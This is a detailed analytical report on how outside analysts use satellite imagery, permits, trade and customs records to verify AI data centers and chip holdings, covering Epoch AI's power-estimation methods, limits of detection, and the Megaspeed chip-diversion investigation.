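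The *Memorandum of Understanding Among the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, and Interior* (2017) sets out the procedure that an order to limit imaging must follow. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State must personally decide that the order is necessary and describe the interest at risk. Commerce must then impose the limits immediately, although it can take a disagreement as far as the president. The limits should apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", and officials must consider milder measures, such as delaying images or lowering their quality.

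According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could take sharp pictures of the country.

A request avoids this procedure. No cabinet secretary has to sign it or give a reason, and it need not be limited to a small area or a short period. Officials can also send one to a Tier 1 company, which they have no power to order. The company may refuse, but the government is a very large customer and also issues its license. Bill Greer, a former Maxar employee who now runs a nonprofit satellite project, said that in such a position "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin" (Murphy, *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*).

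The licenses of American operators in every tier require them to offer any government, on request and on reasonable terms, the images they hold of its territory, unless the law or the license forbids it. This helps a government that faces a challenge. Chinese officials, for example, could have asked Planet for its pictures of Yumen and checked the silo count themselves.

Another condition bars American companies from distributing images of Israel that are sharper than those the Commerce Department finds are available from commercial sources. The department set this limit at 0.4 m in 2020. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has never declared any. The condition protects only Israel, and the rules contain no similar protection for China, Russia or Iran.

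### What other satellites could have done at Yumen

If Planet had withheld its images of Gansu province in 2021, analysts would have had to buy images elsewhere. The table shows what those would have cost at 2026 list prices and how large one of the inflatable domes would have looked in them. The table uses areas of 400,000 km² for Gansu and 1,110 km² for the silo field.

| Images | Pixels on one dome | All of Gansu once (archive / new) | Silo field once (archive / new) |
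|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 m | 41 | free | free |
| Airbus SPOT, 1.5 m | about 1,800 | $1.0 million / $1.4 million | $2,800 / $3,900 |
| Airbus Pléiades, 0.5 m | 16,500 | $5.0 million / $8.5 million | $13,900 / $23,600 |

Airbus images could have confirmed the find for the price of a used car, but using them to search the province would have cost a million dollars, which no research center would have spent on a hunch. Airbus is European and needs no American license, but European governments can also ask it to withhold images. The company would not tell CJR its policy on the Middle East.

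A few dozen standard tiles of free Sentinel-2 images from the European Space Agency could have covered Gansu, and the archive would have shown the ground changing from the spring of 2020. Roderick Lee used Sentinel-2 images to find the third silo field, but only after the first two had been found and analysts knew what to look for. Someone who came across the first grid in such blurred images might well have taken it for a wind farm. Without Planet's images, the discovery would probably have come later, or only after a hint from a government with better ones.

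Reporters covering the Iran war used the free European images to follow oil tankers and the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, mapped damage with radar data from a sister satellite. But Christoph Koettl of the New York Times told Murphy that he could not make out cars in the European images.

Chinese companies could have photographed the domes at Yumen as sharply as Airbus, but they probably would not have sold an American researcher pictures of a new Rocket Force base. They are far more useful for looking at the United States and its allies. According to Militarnyi, Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images of the Middle East, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. One Chinese firm, MizarVision, published images of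 American military activity during the war. In May the United States imposed sanctions on it and two other companies for supplying images to Iran, which may make it illegal for American researchers to buy from them.

Image suppliers in rival countries together cover more than any one of them does alone. If the United States and China both declared their data centers, the US government could ask American companies to blur images of the American sites, but it could not stop a Chinese company from selling images of them. An analyst in Jakarta or São Paulo could buy from both American and Chinese companies, though the law may forbid an analyst in the United States or China from doing so.

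### Records that a government can close

A country can close its own databases, even though it can't stop foreign satellites from passing overhead. For years, Chinese company registers, purchasing notices and academic papers were open to anyone. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, reviewed about 66,000 Chinese military purchase records and found orders for AI chips, nearly all of them American-designed.

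Much of this access narrowed soon afterward. Users abroad could no longer open some Chinese company databases, and Wind, a Chinese financial data firm, stopped giving some foreign clients company registration data. In April 2023 CNKI, the largest database of Chinese academic papers, cut off foreign universities from dissertations and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that American think tank studies based on public data had prompted the restrictions. A revised anti-espionage law that took effect in July covers any documents or data that bear on national security, so a person in China who looks up a record for a colleague abroad now takes a real risk.

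Some Chinese records are still open. In 2025 the same Georgetown group published a study of more than 2,800 AI-related notices of Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024. But officials can decide which notices stay up, so analysts see only a selection. Once a notice disappears, readers have to trust the analyst's saved copy, unless an independent web archive also captured the page. The researchers who used Chinese tenders to study the camps in Xinjiang had the same problem.

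Governments decide which customs records become public, and most analysts get them through paid databases such as Panjiva and ImportGenius. American law makes the cargo lists of ships public, but importers can ask for their names to be withheld. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the law does not cover aircraft, so the public lists leave out most expensive electronics, which usually travel by air. India made it a crime in 2022 to publish the details of individual shipments without authorization. China releases totals by product and partner country but does not name the importers.

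A Chinese ministry can buy the same subscription as an American researcher, so analysis of these data still counts as open-source. But the data are much harder to check than a photograph. Several companies may have photographed the same building on the same day, whereas only the customs services at the two ends of a shipment record it, and one of those services may belong to the accused country. Sellers often forbid customers to republish their records in bulk, so most readers see only the analyst's summary.

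### Who pays the companies and the analysts

Defense and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and expanded by more than 50 percent in 2025, CJR reports. Planet's customers include the US Navy, an American intelligence agency that analyzes satellite images, and the German and Swedish militaries. Vantor works for the US Army and Space Force. American defense and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59 percent of some operators' revenue, according to a New York Times figure repeated by MigNews. *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the American military also buys commercial pictures of China's navy.

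These contracts affect which pictures reach the public. In March, Vantor promised not to delay the images of Iran that it gives journalists through its news program, but said the program had never included pictures of American or allied forces, according to The Spokesman-Review. A reporter who relied on the program could therefore count destroyed Iranian missile launchers but not destroyed American radars.

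The research groups depend on fewer and smaller donors. Private foundations, most of them American, pay for much of the Federation of American Scientists' work on nuclear arsenals. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest private funder in the field, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding it. Such foundations influence which countries and weapons the groups study, although they generally want fewer nuclear weapons and are unlikely to act for the Pentagon.

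For AI, the interests are also commercial. Epoch AI, which maintains the database of large data centers, has received most of its money from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, paid Epoch AI to develop a mathematics test, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have disclosed this sooner. Both companies use the kind of data centers that Epoch AI tracks. Nobody has shown that the money affected an estimate, but a government that had to answer one of Epoch AI's findings would bring up the funding.

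One analyst can have many institutional ties. Jeffrey Lewis's biography on the site where he and Eveleth announced the Yumen find lists a post at Stanford University and membership in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. He also sits on a National Academies committee that holds talks with experts from China, Russia and India. He joined the State Department's advisory board in 2022, so that seat cannot have influenced his 2021 reporting on Yumen. The Anthropic post would matter more if he accused one of the company's competitors of hiding a data center, and someone without such a tie should then repeat the work before anyone relies on it.

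To reduce the dependence on governments, Greer's nonprofit, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite from a country outside American control for journalists and aid groups to use, but it still has to raise the money. The future of public programs is also uncertain. The Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat satellite and told NASA to study whether private companies could take over Landsat's role.

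### Where checking the evidence falls short

The usual reply to these worries is that anyone can check published evidence, such as the satellite images of the Xinjiang camps, no matter who paid for it.

An even better example comes from the Iran war, when Iran released satellite pictures of what it said were more than 100 successful strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Iran had strong reasons to exaggerate, and an Australian mapping company was tracking a surge of fake satellite images at the time. Reporters at the Washington Post laid the Iranian pictures over older Planet images and free European ones and concluded that Iran's were genuine. According to CJR, they counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the structures were missing from Iran's pictures, and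 the reporters found them by searching Planet's archive.

American newspaper journalists used an enemy government's images to correct their own government in wartime. This is strong evidence against the view that such researchers simply serve Washington. It also shows that a biased source can supply good evidence if others have something to compare it with.

Nobody outside a company can repeat an analysis of images that the company never releases. The pictures of the school in Minab reached reporters because Planet imposed its first delay six days after the war began. If the indefinite hold had started on the first day, the Pentagon's denial would have been much harder to test. A blackout also makes it hard to interpret searches that find nothing. If analysts report no new construction in a region, readers need to know whether the analysts saw bare ground or had no images.

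It also fails to correct for which country analysts choose to study. Suppose two countries each hide two missile bases, and outside analysts spend nearly all their time on one country. They have an 80 percent chance of finding each hidden base there and a 10 percent chance in the other country. On average they will find 1.6 bases in the first country and 0.2 in the second, so the first will appear to have cheated eight times as much.

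Research groups could make this bias visible by publishing which areas they searched, how often and with what images, even when they found nothing. A government accused of hiding a base could then see whether anyone had looked as hard at its rivals.

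## What can be learned about an AI data center from outside

Outside analysts have to infer how many chips a data center holds from what stands around the building, whereas inspectors inside could count them. Epoch AI's database is the main public attempt at this. It opened in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and a year later it listed 99 sites in several countries. Epoch AI estimates that these have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. For comparison, New York City's total electricity demand peaks at about 11 GW.

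### Finding and recognizing a site

Analysts usually begin their search for data centers with leads from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch's analysts learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, for example. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched Google Earth for large areas of freshly cleared land, found one, and saw that its buildings matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Looking for one site sometimes turns up others. While searching Ohio for part of Meta's Prometheus complex, the analysts found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

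From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts look for a combination of equipment on and around it. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, and they sit beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and cables. Chinese builders often put a substation inside a plain building, which leaves only the cables visible. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that a substation next to a data center may serve other customers. It also notes that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

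Free Sentinel-2 images are enough to date a data center's construction, but counting the fans on each cooling unit requires images with a resolution of about 30 cm. Permits provide some of the missing information. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less than that, so an analyst who relied on the permit alone would underestimate their power capacity.

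### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI's analysts studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. They then use these formulas, given here in slightly simplified form:

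- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak overhead
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The peak overhead is the ratio of the whole site's maximum power to its computers' maximum power. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient sites, and 1.4 for most others. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server, the network and other IT equipment.

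For example, the analysts had six sources on power at Stargate Abilene, a complex in Texas that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Some were direct reports, and others were based on cooling equipment or chips. The estimates of total power for each building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW), and the analysts settled on 147 MW. Dividing by 1.4 to account for peak overhead leaves 105 MW for the computers.

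The next step requires the power per chip. Epoch AI starts from the rating on the manufacturer's data sheet and, for many servers, multiplies it by 1.74 to cover the other equipment. Globaïa (2026), which makes data visualizations, published a copy of Epoch AI's data that lists 20,096 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a 42 MW site in Norway. That is about 2.1 kilowatts (kW) per chip, which implies a rating of 1.2 kW for the chip alone. At 2.1 kW each, 105 MW is enough for 50,000 chips.

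Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records that on November 1, 2026, the analysts added 206 MW and 100,800 newer B300 chips to their estimate for Abilene. That is roughly two buildings like the one in the example, and the power per chip, about 2.0 kW, is consistent with it. But the two results share many assumptions, so their agreement does not show that the chips are there.

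Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures have an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 50,000 chips therefore corresponds to a range of 36,000 to 70,000. Abilene has better evidence than most sites, and its six power figures imply between 47,000 and 65,000 chips.

The cooling units could not disprove a declaration of 40,000 chips for such a building, but they would justify challenging a declaration of 20,000. Totals across several sites are easier to check than single buildings because some errors cancel out. If the estimates for ten equally large sites had unrelated errors of this size, the estimated total would have an 80 percent chance of being within about 11 percent of the truth. But an error in an assumption that affects every site, such as the power each chip needs, would not cancel out.

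The wording of a declaration could also lead readers to miscount chips. Nvidia's GB200 contains two B200 chips, but people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200" usually mean 50,000 B200s. A reader who took the phrase literally would count twice as many chips as there are.

### How accurate the power estimates are

The best test so far comes from Omaha, Nebraska, where one of Google's buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m wide. The model's estimate of their combined cooling capacity was 210.5 MW. A permit lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat for every 3 gallons a minute, which gives 211.7 MW, less than 1 percent above the model's estimate.

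Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and its estimates were nearly perfect for both. At other sites, its model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of less certain figures, such as a power estimate based on a reported number of chips. The errors were larger at first, and the analysts adjusted the model partly to fit these same figures, so it will probably do somewhat worse at new sites. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, actual capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. A factor of 1.4 is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty, between that range and the smaller errors found so far.

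The model also depends on analysts identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They caught the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size. A mistake that only doubled the estimate might have gone unnoticed.

### The same power can run very different chips

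Computing capacity is harder to estimate than power. Epoch AI expresses it in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the example building at Abilene has roughly 126,000 H100e.

In November 2026 the analysts revised their entry for a Huawei site at Wuhu in eastern China. According to the Epoch AI log, their estimate of its power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but their estimate of its computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. The capacity estimate fell because the analysts changed their assumption about the chips inside, from about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to a mixture of about 173,000 chips, nearly half of them H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

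The table compares Abilene with five Chinese sites. Its figures come from the log and from Epoch AI's database entries *Huawei Horinger*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW | Chips assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, United States | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | mostly Nvidia B300 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
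| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 118 | 48,000 | 410 | not given in the log |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 270 | Huawei and Nvidia mixture |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 | Nvidia H20 |

Abilene has more than six times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Zhangbei. If Alibaba secretly filled its 169 MW with the newest American chips, the site would have about 209,000 H100e rather than 32,000, and its cooling units might look much the same.

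For most sites, the analysts infer the chip type from who owns the building and which chips that owner was buying three months earlier. At VNET's site, they list ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as both the owner and the user of the chips, but mark both as speculative. Their figures for Horinger assume that 76 percent of the racks are full, the rate reported for the whole district. A declaration that gave chip types would therefore be far harder to check from outside than one that gave only megawatts.

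### Two tests of what companies said

In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published two comparisons of company claims with images. One concerned a 100 MW data center in Ajman, where the Emirati company Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, so the claim was true.

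On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that builders had not yet finished laying the foundations, and in images from May 28 and June 10 they still seem to be covering the ground with concrete slabs. The metal frame did not look nearly finished until August 22. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company also delayed its opening, which it had first promised by the third quarter of 2025. By April it expected to complete only an initial phase, in December 2026.

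Khazna had a commercial reason to appear ahead of schedule. Under a treaty that limited computing power, a company would be more tempted to appear behind schedule or to leave a building out of its declaration. Images could expose an understatement about construction just as well as an overstatement, if analysts knew where to look.

The other comparison concerned gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. By April 2025, photographs taken from a plane had shown 35 of them, 20 more than the available permits would cover. According to the Federation, local people complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

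Of all the AI cases so far, this one comes closest to a successful challenge. Outsiders counted more turbines than the limit allowed, and the company changed what it was doing. The photographs prove only that 35 turbines were there. The Federation calls this a clear violation, but whether each turbine needed a permit is a legal question, and some may not have been running. The setting was also favorable, because the site's location was public, a plane could fly over it, and residents had a local authority to complain to.

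The same site provided a rough check on power estimates. Memphis's utility had published the capacity of two of the three substations there, and the power they supplied came to 8 and 142 MW. The third looked about as big as the larger of the two, which suggested another 150 MW and a total of 300 MW. The utility had already announced that total, so the estimate was not a prediction.

The report's author had helped Epoch AI to label its satellite images, so these cases are not an independent audit of Epoch AI's work.

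### Telling whether a site is running

A finished building can be empty, just as a silo can. At VNET's site, the Epoch AI analysts generally assumed that a building began operating three months after construction ended, to allow time for installing computers. That is a guess based on normal commercial behavior, but a state that wanted to mislead observers could build halls and leave them unused.

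Sometimes the images provide direct evidence of whether a building is operating. In a December 2025 image of Alibaba's Zhangbei site, some fan openings on two buildings appeared to have snow in them. Warm air would have melted it, so the Epoch AI analysts concluded that those cooling units were off and the others were on. At Horinger they looked for colored fringes on the fans, which appear when the blades are moving because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment. The Epoch AI entry also mentions water vapor over the cooling towers of a building that was running. A second building had no vapor and still had a crane above it, so the analysts didn't count it as operational until two months later, when they saw fringes on its fans and cars parked outside.

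Thermal images can show this more directly, and at night. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large site at Rockdale, Texas. SatVu, which sells such images, says that heat from the rooftop chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. The company launched its second satellite in March 2026. The Rockdale image has a resolution of 3.5 m, so a cooling unit the size of a 12 m shipping container covers only two or three pixels. An analyst could tell which rows were warm but could hardly examine single units. The older Landsat heat sensor has a resolution of 100 m, so a whole building may fit inside one pixel. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, which are sharper but require someone to fly a drone near the site.

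Thermal images would be most useful if an agreement required a country to shut down a data center or keep it idle. A warm row of chillers would then be grounds for a challenge. But the images cannot show what the computers are doing. The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and a hall full of AI chips would give off the same heat.

### How much of the world's computing power analysts have located

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It put a 90 percent chance on the true share being between 30 and 79 percent. The world total comes from estimates of chip sales, which are also highly uncertain. Coverage has about tripled since the database opened, when it was 15 percent.

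In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent of AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. Globaïa's copy of the data from that month adds up to 13.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If that was 44 percent of the total, unlisted sites held another 17.7 million H100e, more than 17 times the estimated capacity of Stargate Abilene today.

Most of these unlisted chips are probably not hidden, not least because the analysts leave out most data centers that opened before 2024.

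Coverage of China is much thinner. In early September, three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Globaïa's *The Build-out* says this reflects what open sources can verify rather than where companies are building. By the end of November, at least five of the 99 sites were Chinese. The five in the table have a combined capacity of about 337,000 H100e, a third of Abilene's.

Two of the five are in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek have all built computing facilities there, and that Alibaba's cloud business operates nearly half of the city's data centers. Neither Ulanqab site in the table has any of those companies' names. Some of the missing facilities may be too small or too old for the database, but a Chinese business magazine was able to learn that they existed.

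Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its coverage more balanced, but this can't make up for missing documents. American counties put permits online, while in China analysts often depend on press reports and announcements, such as a local government's statement that a building at Horinger had passed its completion check. If both countries declared their data centers today, outside analysts could check the American list much more thoroughly.

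### What escapes

What outsiders can learn about an AI data center depends most on its size. The analysts say that sites under 100 MW are less likely to attract attention and could together hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect facilities down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. The figures differ because a 100 MW site is big enough to make the news, but an analyst looking at a picture of the right place can recognize a site of 10 MW.

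| Size (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling | How common it is on American commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12 m container | Packaged air conditioners on 43% of buildings |

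Koopmanschap and Barten reason that 10,000 H100e fit into a building of about 2,000 m², where an array of cooling towers looks out of place. At 1,000 H100e the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 it looks like an ordinary air conditioner. Their main empirical support is a test of a program that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that the detection limit rests on this single analysis.

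Their own figures suggest that a state could easily get around the limit by putting its 10 MW into a building ten times larger than necessary, where cooling towers are common. They accept that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state actively conceals them, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Better chips also shift the limit by providing more compute for the same power. At Abilene's density, 10 MW already provides more than 12,000 H100e.

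Some data centers have little visible cooling even when they are large. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of its own Trainium chips. Epoch AI's analysts can recognize such a building, as they did in Mississippi, but their cooling model does not work on it. The analysts expect the design to become less practical as chips need more power in less space.

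Shared buildings cause a similar problem. xAI rents part of a data center in Atlanta, and nobody looking at the roof can tell which cooling units serve its chips. Epoch AI's figures of 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 older chips come from documents submitted to a county development authority and reported by Business Insider.

An AI data center is easier to hide at an old industrial site. An aluminum smelter, a paper mill or a bitcoin mine already has a substation and draws a large, steady load, as a data center does. American officials have identified 137 bitcoin and other cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10 GW, so heavy power use alone would not be enough to identify one that had switched to AI. The conversion might still be visible, because AI chips need powerful cooling. At Zhangbei, the analysts tracked the installation of new chillers building by building.

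A mine or an excavated cavern hides a data center completely. The data center still has to release heat through vents or water pipes, but an analyst would have to know which hillside to watch. Builders could also generate power on site and pass the construction off as mining.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) argue in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that the sea is a less practical hiding place. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would need 150 to 200 MW, which would take 75 to 100 sealed capsules on the seabed at 2 MW each. Their heat would be difficult to detect, though. Releasing 200 MW into a current 100 m wide and 10 m deep, moving at 0.17 m per second, would warm the water by 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the warming would usually be smaller. SatVu's new satellite would not help,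 because it records the wrong part of the infrared spectrum for measuring sea temperatures accurately.

Building and maintaining such a site would be much harder to hide than running it. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables required. These ships normally broadcast their positions. Large clusters also break down often. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour, and many repairs must be done by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to use a cavern or an ordinary-looking factory.

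### Why silos were easier to find

Data centers are hard to find from images alone because they vary from company to company and often stand among other large buildings. The domes at Yumen, by contrast, were all alike and stood in a regular grid in empty desert.

Automatic classification may change that, but the test Koopmanschap and Barten cite does not show that it has. A program can recognize data centers well and still be of little use in a search if it also flags too many other buildings. In a country with 200,000 large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 would produce about 2,000 false alarms. At the list prices given earlier, buying one archived half-meter image of each of those buildings, at the minimum order, would cost about $625,000, compared with about $14,000 for the entire Yumen field.

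Data centers are easier to monitor than missile silos in that they need a large power supply and must shed heat for as long as they run. A loaded silo can stay closed for years, using little power and giving off little heat. Analysts who miss a data center's construction have another chance to detect it each time a satellite passes over while it is running.

Splitting a large stock of chips across smaller sites also creates more sites for outsiders to find. Matching Abilene's capacity with 10 MW sites would take about 82 of them, and spreading the chips out would make it harder to use them together to train one large model. If each site had a 5 percent chance of being found, independently of the others, outsiders would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, which would be enough to prove a declaration incomplete. But on average they would find only about four of the 82, and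 they would have no way of knowing how many were left.

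## Counting a country's AI chips from trade and company records

Outside analysts can also check a total by counting the chips a company or country has bought or made, without having to locate data centers. Researchers have tried this for one company in Singapore and for all of China.

### Megaspeed's unexplained 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers. It grew out of a Chinese gaming business and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and officials suspected Megaspeed of passing chips on to China. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used the trade database ImportGenius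 to trace nearly $2 billion of Megaspeed's purchases. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions.

That December, Bloomberg published a larger count based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, quotes the main figures. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's staff had visited its sites and cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. That left about 50,000, more than a third of the imports, without a public explanation.

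This is the same subtraction used for the hypothetical missile state's imported cranes. The missing quantity is large. At 2.1 kW per chip, 50,000 Nvidia B200s would fill one building at Stargate Abilene.

Anyone who pays for the customs records can recount the imports, but the figure of 86,000 subtracted from them came from Nvidia, which could enter the buildings. Nvidia also had an interest in the result, because a large gap would suggest that it had sold its chips carelessly. Congress has since questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Nvidia's interest affected the count at all, it probably made the number of chips found too high and the gap too small.

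The two counts are also hard to reconcile. According to a summary of Bloomberg's report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, more than half of the imported GPUs belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, but Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwells. If so, the imports included fewer than 68,000 older chips, but the sites must have held about 80,000. The figures may come from different visits. If not, the customs records missed more than 10,000 older chips, and more than 60,000 imported Blackwells are unaccounted for.

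### Innocent and guilty explanations

Chips can be absent from a data center for ordinary reasons. Some may have been in storage. A letter released by Senator Cotton's office in October 2025 mentions a Malaysian data center where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Nvidia's staff also may not have visited every site. They cataloged servers that Megaspeed owned, so their count would leave out any it had imported for another company or legally resold.

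Recent deliveries explain little of the gap. One batch of Blackwells had arrived only a month before Bloomberg's report, but most had arrived more than six months earlier. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so the late batch presumably came from another supplier. In that case, the batch recorded by customs might be missing from Nvidia's own sales records.

The import total could also be too high. Megaspeed bought chips through a Malaysian subsidiary and sent some of them to Indonesia. A server that passed through customs in both countries would appear twice in the combined records unless someone removed the duplicate. Analysts also have to convert counts of servers and racks into counts of chips, and they may count a GB200 as either one chip or two.

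The incriminating explanation is that Megaspeed or one of its buyers sent the chips to China. Smugglers in other cases made false customs declarations, used shell companies or removed GPUs from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware. A count therefore shows only that the chips were there on the day of the visit. But Chinese use alone would not prove smuggling. Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed rents chips to the Chinese company Alibaba, and that American rules allow such rentals if the chips stay outside China.

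Analysts can use electricity capacity as a partial check without relying on Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed's landlord at a Malaysian site ended its contract and gave its 68.4 MW to another company. That is enough to power about 33,000 B200s. All 136,000 GPUs would need between 200 and 290 MW, depending on how many were older models. Megaspeed had other sites, so this figure alone cannot show whether it had enough power for everything it imported, but a full list of its leases could. American officials had noticed that its imports did not match the data center capacity it had disclosed.

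### Where the investigations stand

The US government was investigating Megaspeed before Bloomberg published its count. In The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments say that Commerce opened a case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

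Revell (2026) reported on November 23, in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, that the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on its Entity List. Companies on this list need a license to buy American technology, and Commerce will normally refuse one to Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any chips had been diverted. The site had found no report of criminal charges as of November 24.

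Singapore's police looked into suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Their investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue.

Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful". On November 12, 2026, it said it was investigating its export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The announcement came 11 months after Bloomberg published the gap, and on the day Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia (he has since returned). A count led by a law firm Megaspeed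 pays will convince few skeptics unless it includes serial numbers that officials can compare with sales records.

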